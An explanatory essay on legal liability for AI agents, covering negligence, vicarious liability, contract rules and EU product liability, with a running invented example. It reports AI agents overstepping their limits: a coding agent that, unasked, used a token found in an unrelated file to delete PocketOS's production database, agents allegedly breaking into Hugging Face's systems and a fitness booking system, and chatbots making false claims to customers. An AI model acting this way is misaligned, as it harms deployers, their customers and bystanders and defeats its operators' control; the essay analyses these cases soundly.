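# Liability for AI agents: who pays when an agent misbehaves, and whether contracts and penalties can control it

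## Who stands behind an AI agent, and how can a loss fall on them?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing files or buying goods, with little step-by-step direction. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for a loss, nearly always with money. An agent can cause a loss by, for example, deleting a company's data or promising a customer a refund that the company doesn't offer. The law and any contracts the companies signed beforehand then determine whether whoever suffered the loss must bear it or can pass it to someone else.

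Few AI agents are the work of a single company, so several parties could usually be held responsible for a loss. Which of them should pay depends a good deal on what each could have done to prevent it, so it helps to start with what each one controls.

### The parties and what each controls

A model provider, such as Anthropic with its Claude models, trains the underlying AI model and offers access to it. Through training, the provider shapes the model's general behavior, such as how closely it follows instructions or what it tends to do when a task goes wrong. But the provider seldom knows which databases a particular customer has connected to the model.

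A builder turns the model into an agent product. Its engineers write the standing instructions that accompany every task, choose the tools (a command line, a web browser, a payment service) and decide which actions need a person's approval. The deployer, which some American bills call the operator, is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business. It decides which live systems the agent can reach, with whose passwords, and whether there is a usable backup. A user gives the agent a particular task. Often the user is one of the deployer's employees, who controls little beyond the wording of the request and how closely to watch the agent's work.

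An agent may also harm a third party, someone who has no contract with anyone behind it. The Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. That person had no say in what the agent did. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also had no say when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

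One company can fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic is both a model provider and a builder, because it sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. A business that makes its own agent from an openly released model is both builder and deployer, and may never have dealt with the people who trained the model. The chain can also include suppliers of data and hosting, who appear in a list that English lawyers studying the subject in 2026 borrowed from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Hosting mattered a great deal in the following case.

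### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, Information Age reported in *Gone in 9 seconds*. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting provider Railway.

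The founder, Jer Crane, told the story on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. During a routine task, the agent ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it turned out to work for everything else too. The agent sent Railway one command, and nine seconds later the production database, the live one that customers depended on, was gone. As far as Crane could tell, the backups were gone too, since they were stored in the same volume.

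The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch, and his team restored the data within 30 minutes, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

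Almost every party involved contributed to this. Anthropic's model generated a destructive command that nobody had requested. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules included warnings against destructive actions, but these were only text, which the software did not enforce. PocketOS had also left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. When critics said the company had allowed the agent too much access, Crane answered, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That is true, but the agent found the token in PocketOS's own file.

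Railway's part is the best documented, because Railway described it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same request from a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to both. He and Crane partly disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab listed narrower ones, confined to one workspace or one project, and conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Those tokens still don't limit what a program can do within its workspace or project. On his description, a customer could not have made an ordinary token that allowed changes to domains but not deletions.

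Crane also gave great weight to what he called the agent's confession. When he asked it why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will write an explanation whenever someone asks for one, and text it generates afterward does not record the process that led to the command. The command itself, along with the token and the missing delay, is stronger evidence.

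The rental firms and PocketOS bore the loss, which was a weekend of emergency work and, Crane expected, some weeks of untangling payment records. Railway did the recovery work. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Tom's Hardware said it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and said he had contacted lawyers. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Neither man put a figure on the damage or mentioned compensation.

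### A running example with invented figures

The following case uses numbers because it is hard to say what any liability rule would change without them. The case and all its numbers are invented.

A parcel company keeps delivery and billing records for its business clients. It deploys a records agent to manage them, which a software vendor built on a model provider's model. An employee gives the agent a routine task, and while doing it the agent deletes one client's records. The client loses $2 million.

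| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| The client's loss from a deletion | $2,000,000 |
| Chance of a deletion in any year | 2% |
| The same chance with an added safeguard | 0.5% |
| Cost of the safeguard | $20,000 a year |
| What the parcel company pays the vendor | $60,000 a year |

The safeguard could be something like Railway's 48-hour delay. The parcel company is the deployer, its employee is the user, and the vendor is the builder. The client has a contract with the parcel company but none with the vendor or the model provider, so it is a third party to those two. One deletion costs the client as much as the vendor earns from the parcel company in 33 years.

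### How the law makes someone pay

Very few cases about AI liability have reached a court, so much of what follows is informed prediction. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, made a careful prediction for England in July 2026, when it published a Legal Statement on harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. Tom Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it concludes existing law can mostly cope. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz wrote in June 2026 that the question of liability remains unsettled in the United States.

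Nobody seems to doubt that the agent itself will not pay. Owing a debt or defending a lawsuit requires legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Human beings and companies have it, but an AI agent does not, and it has no money. According to the law firm Freshfields in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasoned that if the system cannot be liable, responsibility has to fall somewhere among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it.

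Some American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's bill was still pending in June 2026, but by September *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, in AI Frontiers, listed it as enacted. In California, AB 316 has since 1 January 2026 barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

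In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, as when a sales representative signs orders for a manufacturer. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of agency law, the principal must agree that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent must consent. Software is not a person and cannot legally consent, so an AI agent is not automatically a legal agent. A court can still ask whether the company behind an AI agent authorised what the agent did, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to do so.

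So the client in the example has to find a person or company to claim from, and a legal reason why they should pay. The natural place to look is a contract. The taskforce expects companies along an AI supply chain to divide liability mainly by contract, and sees no special difficulty in doing so for AI. If the parcel company promised to keep the records safe, it has broken that promise, and the client does not need to show how the agent went wrong. The client has more to prove if the company promised only to take reasonable care of the records.

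The client has no contract with the vendor, so it must rely on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, that the vendor fell short of the proper standard, and that this caused a loss the vendor could have foreseen. Selling a records agent that can erase a client's whole file without anyone's approval might well fall short of that standard. According to Whittaker's summary, the taskforce thinks a careless user or the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, while the maker of a general-purpose model is mostly unlikely to be liable where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. On that view, the vendor is more likely to be liable than the model provider.

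English and American courts are warier of negligence claims for lost money alone than of claims for injury or damaged property, which can make it harder to win damages for destroyed data. The taskforce notes that courts may reduce damages where claimants contributed to their loss. If PocketOS sued, the defendant would surely raise the token in the readable file.

Strict liability would suit the client better, because a defendant would then have to pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care. In England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the taskforce reads it as covering AI only inside physical things such as robots, which would exclude the records agent because it is pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if American courts see AI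 as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Where there is neither strict liability nor fault, the taskforce says in a phrase quoted by Freshfields, the risk of harm "lies where it falls", which in this example is on the client.

That leaves vicarious liability, under which one person answers for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer does for an employee. If a human clerk at the parcel company had carelessly deleted the records, the company would be liable however well it had chosen, trained and supervised the clerk. But an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, and so, as SCL reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such. The company is still liable for an employee who uses the agent carelessly, for instance by telling it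 to clear the wrong folder. If the instruction was sensible and the agent made the mistake on its own, however, no employee has committed a wrong, and the client must show that the company, or someone else in the chain, was itself at fault.

The taskforce still considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons writes in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Even so, the client now has to prove something about the company that would not have needed proving if a clerk had done the same thing.

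### Paying the injured party and sharing the cost

What the companies owe the client is separate from how they divide that sum among themselves, but the two are easy to confuse because both are called "who is liable".

Suppose a court orders the parcel company to pay the client the full $2 million. The vendor had given the parcel company an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss from specified claims, and it covers half of any claim by a client. The vendor therefore pays $1 million, so each company loses $1 million and the client receives $2 million. Without the indemnity, the parcel company would bear the whole loss, but the client would still receive $2 million as long as the parcel company could pay.

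The client never signed the contract between the two companies, so that contract cannot reduce the client's claim. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz make the same point about consumers and regulators, and add that courts may scrutinize a disclaimer from a party that in practice designed or controlled the agent. But if the client's own contract with the parcel company contains a liability cap, which limits the total one party can owe the other, the client may recover far less than it lost.

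Contracts between companies usually start out favouring the seller. Clifford Chance warned in *Agentic AI* (2026) that under many agreements for AI agents the customer ultimately bears the risk of what the agent does, and that unless the customer negotiates hard, suppliers typically provide the software "as is", disclaiming responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. The parcel company, as the customer, could owe its client $2 million over a product that costs it $60,000 a year, and recover little or nothing from the vendor that made it. PocketOS was in a similar position. Rental firms could seek compensation from it for their lost weekend, and it would have to bring any claim of its own against its suppliers, Anysphere and Railway.

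## When does the deployer answer for what its agent does?

Someone who suffers a loss because of an AI agent will usually claim first against the deployer, since that is the company they know. The strength of the claim depends largely on what the agent did. If it told a customer something false, recent decisions mostly favour the customer. If it bought something, American law has had rules for purchases by software since 1999. If it destroyed something, the claim is harder to win, because negligence depends on what the company itself did wrong, which may be very little.

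### False statements

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still get its cheaper bereavement fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not give the reduced fare after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and asked for the refund within the week. After months of emails, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

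Tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid for the flights and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase that made the case famous is therefore his reading of the argument, not the airline's wording. The argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers. Rivers rejected it for a simpler reason, which was that the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for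 everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link, but had no reason to trust one part of the site over another.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so in principle Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless. Rivers found that it had been, though he had no evidence of how the chatbot was built or tested because Air Canada supplied none. He seems to have inferred the carelessness from the wrong answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this case and a German one as a possible sign of courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. That may go too far, because a company with good testing records could argue that it had taken care, which Air Canada never tried to do. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms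 that it said protected it, so the case leaves open whether a disclaimer would have worked.

The defendant in the German case was better prepared. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, is run by two doctors known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website falsely told an enquirer that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled in its favour in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer advice body, has put the judgment online.

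Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages, which made no false claim about the two doctors. It also said the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decided any particular answer. Even assuming this was true, the judges ruled against the company because it had chosen to run the chatbot and had set the limits within which it answered. As proof, they noted that the false claims stopped once the company responded to the complaint by having an instruction added to answer neutrally about specialist titles, along with a filter that blocked the word. The judges also rejected the company's argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. They thought that many people trust a machine more than a person, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot for customers if it believed they distrusted the answers. They left open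 what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

Two weeks later a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Searching for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also connected the publishers with unrelated firms. None of the pages linked beside the summary made that connection, and the first one listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

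Google relied on the protection that German courts give to search engines, which have to act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges said this protection exists because a search engine cannot check what strangers put on their websites, and because the internet would be practically unusable without search engines. They found that neither reason applied to an AI Overview, since Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it and people could manage with the links alone. The judges therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, noting that Google had introduced the system and that only Google had any influence over its algorithms.

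The judges also asked whom the publishers could sue if Google were not responsible. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. The same argument applies outside search whenever a model makes a false claim that appears in none of its sources. If an agent wrongly tells a client by email that the client's bill has been waived, there is no other author to sue.

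German rulings are less consistent than Vetrugno (2026) suggests in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, which sees a convergence and cites courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat these summaries as Google's own commercial communication. The judges thought users understand them as drawn from other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, whereas the publishers in Munich relied on a company's right to protect its reputation, so both decisions can stand for now. Google plans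 to appeal the Munich ruling, the trade magazine Security Management reported, and the Hamm judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Each German court ordered a company to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, but neither awarded damages. Aesthetify also had to pay €260 toward the cost of the association's warning letter. German law generally requires fault for damages outside a contract, but not for an order of this kind. The rulings are therefore good evidence that a court will treat a chatbot's words as the company's own, but they don't establish that the publishers, or a misled patient, could recover money from a company that had taken reasonable care.

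Air Canada and Aesthetify are also more like a typical deployer than Google is. Google trained the model, built the product and deployed it, so its case doesn't show which of those roles mattered. Aesthetify hired someone else to do the technical work and was still responsible.

### Contracts and purchases

An agent that buys things raises a different problem. A contract traditionally requires two parties to agree, but when one program accepts another's offer, no person has agreed to that purchase.

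American states addressed deployer responsibility before modern AI existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to one without anyone reviewing it. An electronic agent is not a legal agent. Under the official commentary, it is a tool, and the person who employs it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

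Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The section leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law and has no rule for an agent that does something its owner did not want.

Section 10 covers changes and errors, but it helps only in limited cases. If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as confirming every large order, and only one of them followed it, that party can escape an error the procedure would have caught. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, say by typing 100 instead of 10, can also undo the transaction if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the mistake, follow the seller's reasonable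 instructions to return or destroy whatever arrived, and have had no benefit from it. A seller cannot exclude this right in its terms.

This protects a person dealing with someone else's machine, but it does much less for a person whose own machine goes wrong. If a shopper's AI agent orders 100 items instead of 10, the shopper has made no error in dealing with the seller's software, at least on the natural reading of the text. The general law of mistake and the terms of the parties' contract then govern the case.

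Suppose the parcel company tells its records agent to renew a storage contract for one year, and the agent signs up for three. The storage company sees only a valid order from a customer's account. If a human buyer had placed the order, a court would apply agency law, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect courts to do something similar with software. The parcel company didn't give the agent actual authority to sign for three years. But it may have given implied authority if it had let the agent agree to multi-year terms before without objecting. It may also have created apparent authority, which arises when a third party reasonably believes, because of the principal's behavior, that the agent has permission. And if the company finds out and knowingly keeps benefiting from the longer contract, a court may treat it as having approved the deal afterward, which lawyers call ratification.

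The insurance case *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972) suggests that a court would probably hold a business to a deal its AI agent made. A driver whose policy had lapsed killed a pedestrian and then paid the overdue premium. He told State Farm's local agent about the accident, but the company's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm said this was a computer error. A federal appeals court held the company to the policy because a computer does only what people have told it to do. That reasoning is weaker for an AI agent, since nobody at the parcel company told its agent to accept three years. A court would more likely have to rely on the storage company's reasonable belief, or on the idea that whoever chooses the tool should carry the risk that it misbehaves.

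Consumers' liability for their agents is less clear. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks it will depend on how much authority the person actually delegated, how they set the agent up, and what confirmations the agent asked for. The firm also considers it unsettled whether someone has accepted a website's terms when only their agent "read" them.

All this assumes that the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. In many legal systems, a party cannot enforce a contract if it knew the other side was seriously mistaken about the terms. Programs do not know things in the legal sense, so a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

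Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program that one of B2C2's directors had largely written. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off market price data. The exchange's software then began closing out some customers' positions, buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. The director had set that price as a fallback for when the program found too few orders to calculate a sensible one. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

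B2C2 won the contract claim by four judges to one. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, meaning they did exactly what their code told them to, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. It asked whether he had written the fallback price knowing that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and intending to take advantage of that mistake. It considered his knowledge from the writing of the program up to the trade. The evidence showed that he had been protecting his own company. Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

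Mance's question is much easier to ask about an AI agent. A court can examine why a programmer chose the number 10, but no programmer chooses the price a language model settles on during a negotiation. The engineers who trained the model had no view about that sale, and the deployer's employee may only have written "get a good price". The trial judge in *Quoine* recognised that the law might have to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Until a court decides such a case, a company that learns its agent has sold something at 250 times its value can't safely assume it may keep the money, even if nobody there planned the sale.

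In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a law on agents that act for consumers. According to his office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, the bill would give agents rights of secure access to certain large online platforms and set up a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Agents would have to act in the user's best interest, protect the user's data and make clear to websites that they have valid authorization. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify technical standards, including for authentication.

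The bill would help settle whether an agent may use a website at all, which companies are now disputing under hacking law. It could also make it easier to prove whose agent placed an order. But the summary contains no rule on who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. The bill could even leave the user worse off in one respect, because a seller would have a stronger case for relying on an order from a registered agent with valid authorization. That would change if the seller could also see limits in the authorization, such as a maximum price.

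The duty of loyalty would not fill the gap either. The summary places the duty on AI agents, but in practice it would have to bind the companies that offer them. It would clearly cover an agent that steered a user toward a more expensive hotel because the hotel paid for the recommendation. But an agent that books the wrong week by mistake has not been disloyal, even though the user has lost the money.

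### Damage caused by the agent

When an agent deletes data or causes other damage, a victim without a contract claim normally has to show that the deployer was negligent. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz say a deployer might fall short in choosing the vendor, testing the agent before use, maintaining human oversight, monitoring the agent's output or responding to problems. They expect the standard to rise as practice matures, so running an agent with little supervision might seem reasonable today but careless in a few years. Widely reported accidents should speed this up. After PocketOS, a company that gives an agent the power to delete live data will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent using that power.

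A familiar American test of carelessness, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the running example, the chance of a deletion without the safeguard is 2% a year, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. The safeguard cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $10,000. It therefore prevents $30,000 of expected loss for $20,000, and a company that leaves it out fails the test. Judges and juries seldom have such figures in real cases, and mostly ask in a general way what a careful company would have done.

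The Hamm judges used this reasoning as a fallback, in case their main argument was wrong. They reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so Aesthetify should have expected the question, foreseen that the chatbot might invent an answer, and dealt with that risk before launch. They treated the speed of the later repair as proof that an earlier one would have been easy. An American court would be more careful with that step, because the federal rules of evidence generally bar a claimant from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence. The client could not normally win by pointing out that the parcel company installed the safeguard a week after the deletion.

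Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law, the law of wrongs outside contract, can handle these problems if courts and legislatures refine it in places. Many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for the usual rules on causation. Herbosch answers that courts have found ways to decide medical negligence cases, which have long raised the same difficulty because it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. He also stresses that some victims had more control than others. A driver chooses to use a self-driving car, but a hospital patient may not even know that AI played a part in the treatment. The parcel company's client is more like the patient than the driver.

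Herbosch is persuasive about causation, but refining how negligence is proved still leaves some losses with the victim. Suppose the parcel company installs the safeguard, tests the agent and supervises it properly. The agent still has a 0.5% chance each year of deleting a client's records, and if it does, the company has not been negligent. Unless the company's contract promised more than reasonable care, the client bears the full $2 million loss.

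### Should the employee analogy apply?

If a careless clerk had deleted the records, the company would be vicariously liable, so both sides have a good deal of money at stake in whether that rule can extend to an AI agent.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a deployer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system, since the system can't commit a legal wrong. The commentary to the American Restatement (Third) of Agency similarly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a malfunction has the same legal consequences as it would for any other tool, even if nobody anticipated it. For example, the owner of a well-maintained drill is not vicariously liable if it breaks and injures a passer-by.

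By contrast, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a corporation should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and runs it for its own benefit. Part of the appeal is that this rule would stop companies from shedding liability by replacing staff with software. Under current English law as the taskforce reads it, the parcel company would shed liability if it replaced a careless clerk with an equally error-prone agent.

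In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, a vendor of hiring software, was the employers' agent. The case does not settle whether software itself can be a legal agent, because Workday is a company, which can commit a legal wrong.

If *Moffatt* means that a chatbot's words are the airline's own, an agent's deletion could likewise be the parcel company's own act, with no need for an employee in between. The client would still have to prove that the company was careless, because a person who deletes records themselves is liable in negligence only if they were careless. Carelessness is easier to prove with statements, because a company is expected to know its own refund policy and a wrong answer about it looks careless in itself. A court might come to see an unrequested deletion in the same way, though it wouldn't have to.

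The employee analogy fits some parts of the employment relationship better than others, and it fits control fairly well. An employer has the right to direct how an employee does the work, and a deployer gives its agent instructions, decides what systems it can reach and can switch it off at any moment. The deployer cannot retrain the model and may not understand why it acted as it did, but employers don't fully understand their employees either. The Hamm judges found it enough that Aesthetify could set limits on the chatbot and have it reprogrammed, although they were deciding whose statement the chatbot's output was, not applying vicarious liability.

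The rule that employers are liable only for acts within the scope of employment is a worse fit. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job. An AI agent has no private life, and nearly everything it does is part of some task. The deployer also could not escape liability by pointing to its instructions. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an employer had to pay after its driver obstructed a rival's bus, even though it had expressly prohibited this. PocketOS's agent broke written rules while trying to finish the job it had been given, which looks much more like the bus driver's conduct than the auditor's. The scope-of-employment limit would thus give deployers of AI agents very little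 protection, and some of them would reasonably object that they had become liable for more than they would be with human employees.

The hardest part is deciding whether the agent's act was a wrong at all. A court could ask whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been negligent, which is easy enough to answer when an agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The comparison is awkward for other mistakes. An agent may read ten thousand files without tiring and then make an error that no competent clerk would make, so a human standard would treat almost every such error as negligence. It would also excuse mistakes that any human would make but that decent software should have avoided. Fraud is harder still, because it requires someone to know that a statement is false or not to care, and the court would again have to find a human whose knowledge counts.

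The proposal could still work. A legislature could make a deployer liable for damage by its agent wherever the deployer would have been liable had an employee behaved the same way. Judges would know how to apply that rule to ordinary carelessness, but it would be a new rule. The taskforce's position is the safer description of English law in 2026, and no American court has clearly adopted the opposing view.

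### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 is narrower. It bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, and so addresses the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada and that Aesthetify made at length.

The law removes one defence but creates no new claim against the deployer, so the client must still prove negligence, breach of contract or some other ground for liability. It also doesn't turn the agent into an employee for whose wrongs the company is liable. DLA Piper points out that defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which is the share of blame that belongs to others.

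Foreseeability is likely to be the difficult issue. The parcel company is not allowed to argue that the agent deleted the records by its own decision, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen a deletion during a routine task. In practice the two arguments could be nearly identical, with the same expert witness explaining how unpredictable language models are, and judges will have to decide how much of this to allow. The foreseeability argument at least directs attention to what the company knew, what it tested and what the agent had permission to do. A company that had read about PocketOS and still gave its agent unrestricted power to delete would struggle to make that argument.

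Under comparative fault, the parcel company could argue that the client should have kept copies of its own records. It could also argue that the vendor should bear a share of the $2 million for selling an agent that could erase a client's whole file without anyone's approval.

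## When are the builder and the model provider liable?

The client in the running example can also bring claims against the vendor and the model provider. A negligence claim would require the client to show that one of them was careless, and their engineers may have been careful. Some claimants have an easier route through strict product liability, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm without proof of carelessness.

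A claimant has to establish that the thing was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of loss the law covers. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from its maker's design. Software customers normally all get the same copy, so disputes about AI agents will mostly concern the design or the warnings. An agent that can erase a client's whole file without approval arguably has a defective design. If the vendor knew that its agent sometimes deleted things during routine tasks and didn't tell customers, the lack of a warning may also be a defect.

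Lawmakers and judges are now more willing to treat software as a product, but the kind of loss that AI agents usually cause is a bigger obstacle for claimants. Product liability developed to compensate people for injuries and damaged belongings, whereas an AI agent is more likely to destroy business data or lose somebody money.

### The EU's new product liability directive

Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 product liability directive covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the old rules, but a big enough update would probably bring it under the new ones, because a substantially modified product counts as a new product under the directive.

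The new definition of a product explicitly includes software. It doesn't matter whether customers install it or use it over the internet. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the text, software includes AI systems, and their providers count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, however, so a reader can't use the directive against an e-book that contains bad advice. This could complicate claims about chatbots, since a dangerous medical answer comes from a software product but is itself arguably information. A deletion doesn't raise this problem, because the complaint is about what the software did.

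A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Judges look at what the public may expect, not what a particular customer hoped for. They must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, which other products it will probably connect to, and whether it can keep learning after the sale. A vendor would therefore have to allow for hosting services like Railway's, which at the time of the PocketOS deletion immediately erased a volume when a program sent the command. The vendor also cannot use the model's unpredictability as an excuse. According to the recitals, a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

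Warnings count toward a product's safety, but they cannot make an otherwise unsafe product safe. A warning in the manual that the agent may delete files would not protect the vendor if the public could reasonably expect the agent to ask first. A better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a claimant could not win just by pointing to a 48-hour delay that the vendor added after an accident.

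The directive normally lets a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect lies in software or updates that the manufacturer still controls, as will often be the case when a vendor hosts an agent and keeps changing it.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Even though nobody fully understands the technology, this defence may be hard to use for unrequested deletions, because they are well known by now and a company's own failure to find the defect is not enough. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. The claimant must always prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although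 new rules on disclosure and some presumptions make this easier.

### Which company counts as the manufacturer?

In the example, the vendor is the manufacturer of the agent. The model is a component, because the directive defines a component as anything, tangible or not, that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the model provider is also liable. An injured person can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to settle the shares between themselves.

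The model provider is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave the provider. Much would therefore depend on why the agent deleted the records. If the vendor let the agent delete files without approval, and the model was no more error-prone than others of its kind, the provider could blame the vendor's design. This defence would be less convincing if the model had disregarded a clear instruction not to delete anything. The PocketOS agent did disregard such instructions, but it ran in a product that did not enforce them, so each company could plausibly have blamed the other.

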